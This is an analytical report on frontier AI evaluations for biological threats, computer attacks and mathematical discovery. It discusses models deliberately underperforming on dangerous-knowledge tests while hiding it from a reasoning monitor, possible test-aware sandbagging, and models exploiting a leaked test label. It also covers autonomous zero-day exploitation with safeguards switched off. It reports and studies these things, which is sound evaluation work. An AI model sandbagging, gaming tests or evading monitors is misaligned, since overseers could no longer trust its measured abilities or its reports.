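The virology test has 322 questions from SecureBio about laboratory problems, and the model must pick every true statement from a list and no false ones. In two other tests, the model reads a protocol with deliberate errors and the bad result, and has to say how to fix the procedure. One of these tests uses common published protocols, and the other uses procedures that scientists had used themselves and written down, which aren't available online. The last test has 60 multiple-choice questions on obscure know-how that a person would normally have to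 get by doing the work or finding someone who had.

For three of the tests, the mark is roughly the score of an expert who does better than 80% of other experts. For the tacit knowledge test, it is the score from giving the most common expert answer to each question.

| High test | Mark | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 50.6% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
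| Published protocols | 54% | 44.4% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 79.2% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 45.3% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

GPT-6 Sol, a less capable model related to Astra, passed two of the four tests. It fell short of the pass mark on the tacit knowledge test by the equivalent of half a question. OpenAI still treated it as High, along with GPT-6 Luna, which passed the same two tests by smaller margins.

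Both models in the table failed on published protocols and passed on unpublished ones. GPT-6 Sol scored almost the same on the two tests, at 44.4% and 45.3%, but the pass mark was lower for the unpublished protocols because the experts found them much harder. A model that mainly recalled published text should have done clearly better on the published protocols. The questions differ in other ways, so this is only a hint that the models can work out some laboratory problems that nobody has written up.

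Refusals make the scores harder to interpret. Astra answered 38 of the 60 tacit-knowledge questions correctly and refused, or only partly answered, another 16. OpenAI counts those 16 as correct to get an upper limit on what the model knows, which raises Astra's score from well below the mark to well above it. If we leave out the 16 instead, Astra gets 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is still above the mark. So the pass doesn't depend on assuming that Astra knew everything it refused to answer, unless it refused mainly the hardest questions.

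OpenAI is considering retiring the tests of tacit knowledge and unpublished protocols because it thinks models may be close to the highest scores the tests can usefully measure. This reason makes more sense for tacit knowledge than for unpublished protocols, where Astra's unadjusted score is below 50%.

### From a good score to a working experiment

These tests compare the model with experts, but the High threshold is about novices. A model that knows more than most virologists will help a beginner only if they can describe the problem properly, recognise good advice and carry it out. Many novices in Active Site's trial failed before they got that far, although they had models that did very well on this kind of question.

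Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia who worked for years in biodefence, reviewed the field in a preprint that he introduces in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026). The preprint is mainly about the gap between biosecurity test results and an estimate of real-world risk. Peppin and colleagues had raised a similar objection in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024). They argued that showing a risk requires both a sound account of how AI would lead to harm and a robust way to test it, and they found existing studies speculative or limited in their methods.

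By that standard, OpenAI's High tests provide half of what is needed. OpenAI gives a clear account of how the harm would happen, with lack of lab skill as the obstacle, and good evidence that the model has relevant knowledge. The tests don't show that this knowledge lets anyone overcome that obstacle. OpenAI partly accepts this, calling the High rating precautionary and saying that further laboratory trials may change it.

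The questions are also tidier than laboratory work, where a novice with a failing experiment has to interpret messy data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces a test with 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI says it built the test because many existing ones use charts and images chosen for scientific papers, which may not include the ambiguous images and conflicting results of routine lab work.

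A low score on these tests would still be fairly reassuring, because a model that can't diagnose a failed experiment is unlikely to help a novice do so. A high score removes that reassurance, but it doesn't measure how great the danger is.

### Prediction as a stand-in for inventing

OpenAI thinks the obstacles to creating a new biological threat include coming up with the idea and designing the pathogen. Its four Critical tests cover only design. In each, the model has to predict the results of experiments that scientists have already done.

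The connection with inventing is trial and error. Someone who could predict on a computer which variants will fail would need fewer experiments. OpenAI tests this with harmless or low-risk subjects:

- For a virus shell of a type used to deliver genes, the model sees 5,000 variants with measurements of how well each one assembles, and must rank another 1,100.
- For a well-studied human protein, it sees measurements for about half of 411 variants, each with a single change, and must predict the rest.
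- For pairings of viruses and host cells, it must predict which ones an unpublished experiment found to be compatible. The experiment used versions of the viruses that can't reproduce.
- For a virus that infects only bacteria, it follows an evolution experiment day by day and must predict which mutations will appear next.

The last three tests use unpublished data, so a model can't have memorized the results. For the human protein, OpenAI also included the well-studied variants in the examples it gave the model and tested it on the obscure ones. Some tests used a version of Astra trained not to refuse, and the table gives whichever Astra score was closer to the mark.

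| Critical test | Mark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus shell | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.534 |
| Human protein | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.273 |
| Viruses and host cells | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.463 |
| Evolving virus (lower is better) | 9.40 | 11.35 | 12.58 | 12.9 |

The scores use different scales. The virus shell score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts all the variants in the right order and about 0 if its order is random. A simple method based on a freely available protein model scores 0.288. The human protein score is R², the share of the variation in the measurements that the predictions explain. Guessing the average every time would score 0, so Astra's 0.40 shows real skill, but its predictions leave most of the variation unexplained.

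The evolution score is a negative log-likelihood, so it is higher when a model gave a lower probability to the mutations that appeared. If the score uses natural logarithms and averages over mutations, a model at the mark would have given those mutations about 24 times the probability that Astra did.

No model passed any of the four tests, and newer models weren't consistently better. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, released about two months earlier, Astra did better on the human protein test, about the same on two others and worse on the evolution test. OpenAI found Astra much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at attacking software, but that progress apparently didn't carry over to predicting laboratory results. GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which OpenAI trained on extra biology data, did better than the ordinary GPT-5.5 on useful biological work but also fell below the Critical level.

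How reassuring this is depends on the marks, which OpenAI set mostly by judgement. It says they are difficult to set, and for the three newer tests it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. The mark for the evolution test also draws on a statistical method that used other runs of the same experiment. The model apparently saw only the run it was predicting, so it could miss that mark for lack of data.

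OpenAI argues that predicting the effect of a single change is easier than open-ended design, so a model that is bad at the first probably can't do the second. This argument is reasonable for a model working alone but weaker for the expert hypothesis, since an expert can get predictions from specialised design software or test the variants in a laboratory. The expert might want the chatbot for something else, such as an idea from a neighbouring field or help running the software.

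### Two tests that OpenAI dropped

The card also gives final results for two Critical tests that OpenAI is retiring, one of them because it gave away a hint about the answer. In that test, the model saw five candidate proteins and had to say which would bind to a target. Exactly one would, but the test was meant to hide that. Some intermediate versions of Astra inferred it from a label in the test's software that contained "single_true".

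That small leak could have mattered a lot, because a model that knows one of five answers is correct can score about 20% by guessing, and the mark was only 30%. The finished Astra scored 0%, compared with 7.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the leak didn't produce a false alarm.

In the other test, the model had to design DNA sequences that would bind strongly to certain proteins. Astra beat a free design program on 11% of the tasks, and the threshold was 90%. Another AI model scored the designs, and no laboratory checked them. OpenAI worried that a better model might learn to imitate the scoring model's mistakes without getting better at biology.

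Both are good reasons to drop a test, but as a side effect, the remaining Critical tests only require the model to make predictions, not to design anything.

### Looking for originality directly

By November, OpenAI was trying to test some of what the Critical tests leave out. Its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, describes several exploratory tests. Turner (2026) quotes these descriptions at length in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*.

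Bio-Probe tests whether a model can tell which hypotheses are worth pursuing. Seven academics supplied 21 results from experiments they did in 2025 or 2026 and hadn't shared publicly. The model reads the background and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the experiment supported it. This ability is close to the sense for a good problem that Polanyi considered tacit. With so few results, the test can only detect a fairly large ability, since guessing by coin toss would get at least 15 of 21 yes-or-no results right about 4% of the time.

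In EUREKA-Bench, the model has to invent a method for a prediction task in computational biology, such as predicting how stable a protein is. OpenAI measures how accurate the method is on results the model hasn't seen, and grades its novelty separately. This is better than a single score because a model has originated something only if its method is both accurate and new. Accuracy is easy to check, but grading novelty still requires a judgement about what other people have already done.

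In a third exploratory test, by Sequitur Research, GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and check the results, which would take several weeks in reality. It designed the experiment, operated the instruments and dealt with its own mistakes, with no human guidance after the start. This is relevant to the other route to a Critical rating, in which a model completes the whole cycle without people. The simulated laboratory was advanced and well equipped, and OpenAI hasn't yet decided what result would be worrying.

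OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to look for new threat ideas using a version of the model without safeguards. OpenAI kept the details secret because publishing them could draw attention to something harmful. Overall, the experts found that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats.

OpenAI told the experts to use short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialised knowledge might when just starting to look for ideas. They used their expertise only to judge the answers. The exercise is therefore evidence against the autonomy hypothesis in biology, at least for this model, but it provides little evidence about the expert hypothesis. A specialist asking pointed questions might get further, as happened in Esvelt's study of mirror bacteria.

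There were also only two judges, and a really new idea may look wrong to an expert. Still, their verdict is more believable because Anthropic found something similar with its own model and different people.

### Could the model be holding back?

All these conclusions assume that the model performed as well as it could. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, noted that GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on the High tests and slightly better overall on the Critical ones. He worried that it might have recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). OpenAI had found more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz doubted that the model deserved a Critical rating in biology, but wasn't confident.

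Hidden abilities matter much more for the Critical rating than for the High one. OpenAI already treats these models as High, so a hidden ability to troubleshoot would change little, but a model with a hidden ability to design new threats could have safeguards that are too weak.

In September, OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, without anyone noticing. On 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9% when told to do badly. OpenAI then told them to hide what they were doing and had an automated monitor read their written reasoning. The monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag covertly.

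That shows an ability, but there is no sign that Astra used it in the biology tests. Astra hid nothing when OpenAI told it that its reasoning was monitored but didn't ask it to hide anything. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that was bad at hiding, also scored about the same as Astra on two of the Critical tests and better on evolution. Astra's low scores are therefore about what one would expect if it were no better at this work than Sol. But they would look the same if Astra had improved and was hiding it, and the two can't be distinguished from the scores alone. Anthropic has the same problem. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

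### SecureBio's assessment

OpenAI also lets outsiders test its models before release. SecureBio had access to GPT-6.2 Astra for less than three weeks, from October 26 to November 13. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports "mixed changes relative to earlier models rather than a distinct step change" overall.

The model was already far ahead of experts in virology knowledge. It scored about 61% on SecureBio's virology test, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%, and about three points more than GPT-6 Astra. It scored the same on a new version that makes it harder to find the answer by a shortcut, so its lead probably doesn't come from exploiting the question format. It improved slightly on human pathogens, but did worse than GPT-6 Astra on molecular biology and very specialised biological knowledge. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* had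 already found that model highly capable on all of SecureBio's biology tests.

Two longer tasks are closer to real work. One directly tests whether a model can replicate harmless technical work, by having it rebuild a published biological AI tool from the scientific papers that describe it. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards reached between 78% and 107% of the published performance, depending on the tool. The other tests whether a model can get past the screening of DNA orders. The same version scored 69.8%, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%. GPT-6 Astra had also produced the first answer to get full marks on that test, but SecureBio's experts were unsure whether the answer would be practical.

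One result was a sign of movement towards design. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to succeed at a SecureBio protein-design task within the task's limits on time and computing power. Specialised software can also design proteins, so the result isn't an invention, but it means a general model can now do some of that work itself.

SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with OpenAI's external filters switched off, refused only 2.1% of requests on the screening test. Within days, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. The two versions might have been equally capable, so a refusal rate doesn't measure what a model could do for someone who got around its safeguards.

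The report is a useful check on OpenAI's own testing, but SecureBio also wrote the virology questions in OpenAI's High tests, so good virology scores in both aren't independent evidence.

### Anthropic's verdicts, and who has to prove what

Anthropic's ratings follow the same pattern. In September 2026, it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its lower threshold, for known weapons. In November, it judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the higher one, for novel weapons. SecureBio's results support the September rating, since Opus 5.5 is level with GPT-6.2 Astra at the top of SecureBio's virology test.

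In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reached both verdicts about a single model, "with some uncertainty". Much of the evidence came from the trials with PhD-level scientists. These trials test the expert hypothesis more directly than OpenAI's predictions do, but they have far fewer data points and more subjective scoring.

The explanation is unlikely to be that AI models can't produce anything new. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes during testing. Theoretical physicists can check a proposed solution on paper, but a new biological design has to work in a living system.

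Both companies rate known and novel biological threats differently partly because they require different amounts of evidence before acting, so the ratings don't by themselves show that AI can help people copy threats but not invent them. For known threats, the companies act before they have proof. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High while saying it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help novices, and Anthropic began to take the risk seriously when it could no longer rule it out. For novel threats, they come closer to requiring proof first. OpenAI concluded that Astra didn't need Critical safeguards because it had passed none of the four tests.

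If both companies required the same standard of proof for known and novel threats, the gap between the two would look smaller. The best laboratory trial found no significant help for novices, so a developer that waited for proof might not have rated any model High. A developer that had to rule out help to experts might already have rated some models Critical, because four prediction tests and a handful of trials are not enough to rule it out. The test scores still differ in the expected direction, with models beating most experts at troubleshooting but falling short of every threshold for design.

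## Tests of AI models in computer security

GPT-6 Astra passed none of OpenAI's tests for designing new biological threats, but in the same month OpenAI decided that the model had reached the Critical level for computer attacks. The evidence is much stronger for computer security partly because attacks are easier to test. Evaluators can run an attack against a copy of the target on their own machines and see whether it gets in, rather than judge whether it looks convincing.

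### From published attacks to new operations

An attack on a computer system can take anything from no original work to a great deal of it. Four tasks, in rising order of originality, cover most of the range:

- Using a published attack. Someone has already written a working program, and the attacker runs it against a system whose owner hasn't installed the fix. This is plain replicating.
- Building an attack for a publicly known flaw. The software's makers have announced the flaw and usually fixed it, and the attacker has to work out how to exploit it on systems that are still out of date. This is replicating if others have done it before, and closer to adapting if nobody has.
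- Finding an unknown flaw and building an attack on it. This is originating, even if the flaw is of a familiar type.
- Planning a new kind of operation. Whoever first locked a victim's files and demanded money for them invented a kind of operation. Ransomware gangs still copy it, even when they break in through a flaw that nobody knew about.

Finding a flaw and building an attack on it are separate skills. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model that spring, could find complex flaws. Anthropic was more worried that the model could also turn those flaws into attacks and combine the pieces into a complete attack.

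The table shows where the main tests of GPT-6 Astra fall, with the slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol for comparison. V8 is the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages.

| Test | What the model starts with | What it must produce | Task | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 older known flaws in V8 | An attack, with credit for progress | Building an attack | 100% | 78.5% |
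| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | 20 recent known flaws in V8 | A complete attack | Building an attack | 31.5% | 5.5% |
| ExploitGym | 869 known flaws in various software | A complete attack | Building an attack | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Browser code containing 183 flaws that others had found | Proof that the flaw exists | Finding a flaw | 85.4% | 79.1% |
| FrontierCyber | Real products and a goal | A complete attack | Mostly finding a flaw and building an attack | 38% | 15% |
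| CyScenarioBench | 10 scenarios with several stages | A whole operation | Carrying out a planned kind of operation | 59% | 27% |

None of these tests is about using a published attack. OpenAI has retired two easier tests that it used for the High rating, because its models were scoring at or near the maximum.

### Why 100%, 31.5% and 85.4% can't be ranked

These three tests award marks differently, and finding a flaw is only part of a zero-day attack. Astra's scores therefore don't establish that it is perfect at attacking old flaws, very good at finding flaws and poor at attacking recent ones.

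ExploitBench is the most generous of these tests. For each flaw, the model gets a short description and the code that fixed it. The model can earn up to 16 points for progress towards a complete attack, and gets all 16 if any of its five attempts succeeds completely.

The 85.4% is for SEC-bench Pro, where the model has to trigger a flaw to show that it exists, but doesn't have to build an attack. People had already found and fixed all 183 flaws, and the model's training data may have mentioned some of them. Flaws that everyone has missed are probably harder to find. The test therefore measures how well a model rediscovers known flaws, which is good evidence of skill but not of originality.

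The 31.5% counts only complete attacks on the 20 recent flaws. Since 31.5% of 20 is 6.3, the score must be some kind of average, probably over repeated attempts (63 successes in 200 attempts would give 31.5%). If each attempt on each flaw had a 31.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five attempts worked would be 1 − 0.685⁵, or about 85%. But if Astra always succeeded on some flaws and never on the others, the score would stay at 31.5% even with five attempts. The scoring rule alone could therefore explain anywhere from none to most of the gap between 31.5% and 100%.

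OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also notes that some of the 20 flaws may not allow a complete attack under the test's conditions, so a score of 100% may be impossible. It gives Astra's score as 39.0%, while an appendix added to the system card later in September gives 31.5%. Both scores are several times higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### What the drop on recent flaws shows

OpenAI built the newer version because it suspected contamination, meaning that the model's training data included the test's answers or similar ones. In one clear case, Astra failed to build a working attack on the flaw it had been given, then used a different published flaw that it recalled from training. The 20 newer flaws became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff, so they can't have been in its training data.

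The drop is what one would expect if memory had inflated the older score. Other models fell even further. GPT-6 Sol, the less capable model in the same family, went from 81.7% on the older flaws to 5.5% on the recent ones. Astra looks only a little better than GPT-6 Sol on the first test and nearly six times as good on the second, so the older test badly understates the difference between them. (GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.5% is a little unfair, because it ran into a limit on the number of steps. With fewer limits, it scored 11.5%.)

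But we can't tell from the size of the drop how much Astra had memorised, because the newer version of the test changed the flaws, the scoring and the targets all at once. The targets now included official releases of Chrome, while the older test had used V8 by itself.

ExploitGym also uses known software flaws, so memory could help, but it gives no credit for partial progress and rejects attacks that use a flaw other than the intended one. Astra scored 42.4%, much closer to 31.5% than to 100%. The comparison is rough because ExploitGym covers a wider range of software, but it suggests that stricter marking explains a good part of the drop.

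Astra's scores on the recent flaws, though lower, suggest that it can do more than copy. A model that relied entirely on remembered attacks would have scored about zero on these flaws, but Astra built working attacks on some of them. Along the way, it also found and used two more flaws that were previously unknown. Another test, SRE-Bench, measures whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code, using programs written privately for the test. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt.

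Knowledge of old attacks presumably still helped, since new browser flaws often resemble earlier ones. Most of what the newer test measures is best described as adapting old attacks.

### Unknown flaws in real products

OpenAI tested more directly whether AI can originate attacks by asking Astra to attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, using flaws that nobody had reported. Usually in such work, a human researcher suggests ideas, points the AI to a promising part of the software and stops it from pursuing dead ends. OpenAI's experts weren't allowed to do any of this, but they supervised the model for safety and checked its results. OpenAI gave Astra a goal, the source code, standard tools, web access and up to 64 AI assistants working under it.

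After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then found that the version they had supplied lacked some of the protections in the official release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours. Both attacks count as originating because they worked and relied on previously unknown flaws. OpenAI's published material doesn't show whether the techniques were also new.

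*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests by Irregular, an outside security company that evaluates AI models. Its FrontierCyber suite uses current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The successes included several zero-days (previously unknown flaws) in widely used products, but not all 86 were discoveries, because some challenges can be solved by using a known flaw in a realistic set-up.

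| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, so the predictions may be a poor guide to what an AI finds difficult. Astra still failed most of the Hard challenges. One of its browser attacks would not have been enough in ordinary use, because the test had switched off a layer of protection. Irregular saw no successful attack on a target with all its extra protections in place.

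### How strong is the case for "Critical"?

A model can reach a Critical rating in computer security by building zero-day attacks on many hardened systems without human guidance, or by devising new attack strategies. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes Astra's Critical rating to the first ability. A model rated Critical for this reason has produced something new, whereas a model could earn a Critical rating in biology by copying known work.

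The public evidence strongly supports the claim that the model worked without human help, but gives weaker support for the claim that it can break into "many" targets. OpenAI describes success against one browser and one operating system, while Irregular tried a much wider range of products and saw no success against fully hardened ones. The two may define "hardened" differently, and neither can publish enough detail to resolve the question while some of the flaws remain unfixed. However, browsers and operating systems are among the harder targets in ordinary software, so a model that can break into one of each within days can probably break into many other products.

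On August 7, OpenAI said that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, tightened its security and paused some internal work with the model. It did not conclude that Astra had reached that level until September 1. Acting before it was sure was more cautious than its approach to new biological threats, where failing four tests was enough for a model to stay below Critical.

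The rating describes what Astra can do with the right tools and access, which is more than the public version offers. At launch, that version refused to build even a demonstration attack.

### The UK institute's hardest network

A real intruder usually has to get into a network, find their way around it and reach their target, which takes more than one successful attack on one program. The UK AI Security Institute tests whether AI models can do this on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks built for practising attacks. Its earlier ranges contained a chain of weaknesses planted for the model to find.

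The AI Security Institute's hardest range, Zero Energy, has no planted way in. It took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The institute published the results on December 1 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

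| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. According to Constantin, the models did original security research, in that they formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute hadn't seen this on its ranges before. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to last much longer. The NCSC responded with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

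Three conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The network had no active defenders, whereas a good security team might notice an intruder within 15 hours and shut them out. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) concludes that the result doesn't show that someone with the public version could break into a real company.

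The effect of the extra access is hard to judge without a run that lacked it. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same access, that access clearly wasn't enough by itself.

Twelve successes in twelve attempts imply a success rate of at least about 74% on this network (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval). But all twelve attempts were on one network, and another company's could be easier or harder.

The institute's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes the aim as testing whether models can discover and exploit an attack path by themselves. Nobody had broken into Zero Energy before, so any successful route was new to that network. The models had to do their own research, so the result shows more than adapting a known attack. But it doesn't show a new kind of operation, because people have been breaking into company networks for decades.

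None of the tests described here clearly covers that last task. Such a test would be difficult to design. Evaluators can run an attack to check whether it works, but they would have to judge for themselves whether the strategy is new, much as Anthropic's reviewers do with biological designs.

### How quickly this changed

The AI Security Institute tracks progress by time horizon, the time a human expert would need for the longest tasks a model can complete with a given reliability, such as 80%. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised the figure to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. The revision raised the estimated growth per year from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. In April, Claude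 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. The institute reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, while the next best model completed an average of 16 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second to finish, and *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* describes a newer version of Mythos Preview that succeeded in 6 of 10. By December, two models could reliably break into a much better protected network with no planted weaknesses. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute increasingly sees these abilities as a by-product of general improvements in programming and independent work. If that is right, a developer could make a model much better at attacking software without trying to.

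### Novices, experts and the model by itself

OpenAI, Irregular and the UK institute tested models rather than people, so their tests don't measure uplift. A security version of Active Site's laboratory trial would measure it by giving the model to some novices and experts, giving others only the internet, and counting how many in each group broke in.

These tests do suggest what a trial might find. If the model can do the whole task alone, a novice who states the goal and doesn't interfere should do about as well as the model. Almost no novice would have broken into Zero Energy without AI, while some experts presumably could have, so novices would gain more than experts on a task like that. Experts would have the advantage on tasks the model can't quite manage, such as Irregular's Elite challenges, where a good idea from a person might be enough to succeed.

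Tokenfeed reports ExploitBench scores for two models with and without occasional nudges from a human, which gives a little evidence of how much a person adds.

| Model | With nudges | Alone | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.51 of 16 | 4.30 of 16 | 28% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 9.90 of 16 | 9.55 of 16 | 4% |

The better model gained less from the nudges. This is weak evidence, since it comes from only two models and the nudges were occasional. An expert who worked closely with a model might add much more. But the result fits what Zhang and colleagues found in biology, where AI often did better alone than with a novice. As models improve, the user's skill may matter less for tasks the model can already do.

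A novice would still face some practical problems. OpenAI's experts chose the targets, supplied the source code, set up a laboratory and noticed that the first browser attack had been tested on the wrong version. A novice might well have missed the mistake, but would have found out as soon as the attack failed on a real browser, and could then have told the model. In Active Site's trial, by contrast, a wrong choice at the start could waste weeks.

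Access is probably a bigger obstacle, because the strongest models have safeguards and the AI Security Institute's results came from models without them. Safeguards are less of a problem for someone using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's monitoring. The institute found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones in 2025 and that the gap had since narrowed, but it warned that this didn't predict whether these models would match the more recent jumps in ability. Real attackers so far seem to be well behind what models can do in tests. In November 2026, the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses it had seen attackers exploit with AI were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

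### Has a novice who only states a goal originated anything?

Suppose a novice gives a goal to a model without safeguards and returns the next day to a working attack on a previously unknown flaw. The attack has no precedent, so this is a case of originating. But it would be strange to say that the novice invented it, since the novice only supplied the goal and still lacks the skill to develop such an attack.

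A new attack does the victim the same harm whether the novice or the model invented it. The autonomy hypothesis predicts that novices can get new attacks from a model, and OpenAI's browser and operating system tests come close to showing that this can happen. The people who stated the goal in those tests were experts, but they weren't allowed to use their expertise to help the model find the attack.

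Controls on access to AI models should work better against novices who depend on a model for everything than against experts, at least until those novices can download an equally good one. An expert who has made a discovery with AI still has the knowledge after the developer closes their account. A novice is left with one attack, which stops working on each system once its owner installs a fix, and needs the model again to find another.

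The amount of detail in the goal also matters. "Get into this company's network" leaves the model to work out the whole method, but a request to look for a particular kind of mistake in a particular part of the program may already contain the hardest part of the discovery. Someone could make either request and claim to have given the model "only a goal". OpenAI's ban on expert hints helps to rule out the more detailed kind, but outsiders would need to see the original instructions to check how much help they contained.

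## New results that AI has produced in open research

Unlike companies that test AI on software flaws, mathematicians usually publish the whole result and sometimes how they got it. This makes it easier to see in mathematics whether AI can come up with anything new and how much of the work people still do.

| Result in 2026 | The AI's part | People's part | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture disproved (May) | The whole original proof | Supplied the problem, then simplified and improved the proof | Outside mathematicians read it |
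| Jacobian conjecture disproved in three or more dimensions (July) | Work leading to the counterexample | Suggested the problem and ran the model | A short calculation |
| 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses refuted (October) | The central algorithm | Set a different problem, then simplified and extended the result | Two specialists, then proof-checking software |
| Riemann hypothesis proved (November) | A crucial late suggestion, among other work | Guided the search | Proof-checking software |

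### Points one unit apart

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. The term c/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do fundamentally better. An internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing, for infinitely many values of n, arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number.

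According to OpenAI (2026), the model disproved the unit distance conjecture while the company was testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems, and nobody had trained it specifically for mathematics or aimed it at this conjecture. Nine outside mathematicians report in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) that the model generated the proof in one go, and that people then used another AI tool to improve the writing.

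Most of the mathematics the model used already existed. Erdős's grid corresponds to one simple number system, and the model replaced it with an infinite sequence of more complicated ones. Number theorists knew that suitable sequences existed, but nobody had successfully applied them to this problem. One of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, had briefly tried to build a counterexample. He had thought of letting the number systems grow more complicated, but found the idea "very scary" to work with.

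Thomas Bloom, another of the nine, explained why people had missed it. A mathematician would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove something that Erdős believed, persist with a generalisation that looked unpromising, and know a distant field well. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the right group of experts would have found the counterexample if they had looked for one, but they had no particular reason to look.

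The model mostly recombined published ideas, but Timothy Gowers would still have recommended the result to one of the best journals in mathematics. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be below its threshold for novel weapons mainly because it did little more than recombine and extend published work, but in mathematics, at least, doing that can be enough for a major discovery.

The original proof gave no value for δ. Will Sawin soon showed that δ can be 0.014. Quanta Magazine calls the improvements made by people, including this one, substantial.

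A single success is little evidence of how often such attempts succeed. Wood points out that the public doesn't see all the times AI has wrongly claimed a proof, and Daniel Litt notes that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from running models on whole lists of problems, only some of which they solved. There is some evidence that this success wasn't pure luck. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a team of AI agents, built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and without internet access, that arrived at the same central idea after 15 rounds of work. But the researchers chose the problem after OpenAI had solved it, so they already knew it was worth attempting.

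### A counterexample that takes minutes to check

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that turn one point into another using only addition and multiplication. The conjecture was, in effect, that if such a map never sends two nearby points to the same place, it never sends any two points to the same place, however far apart.

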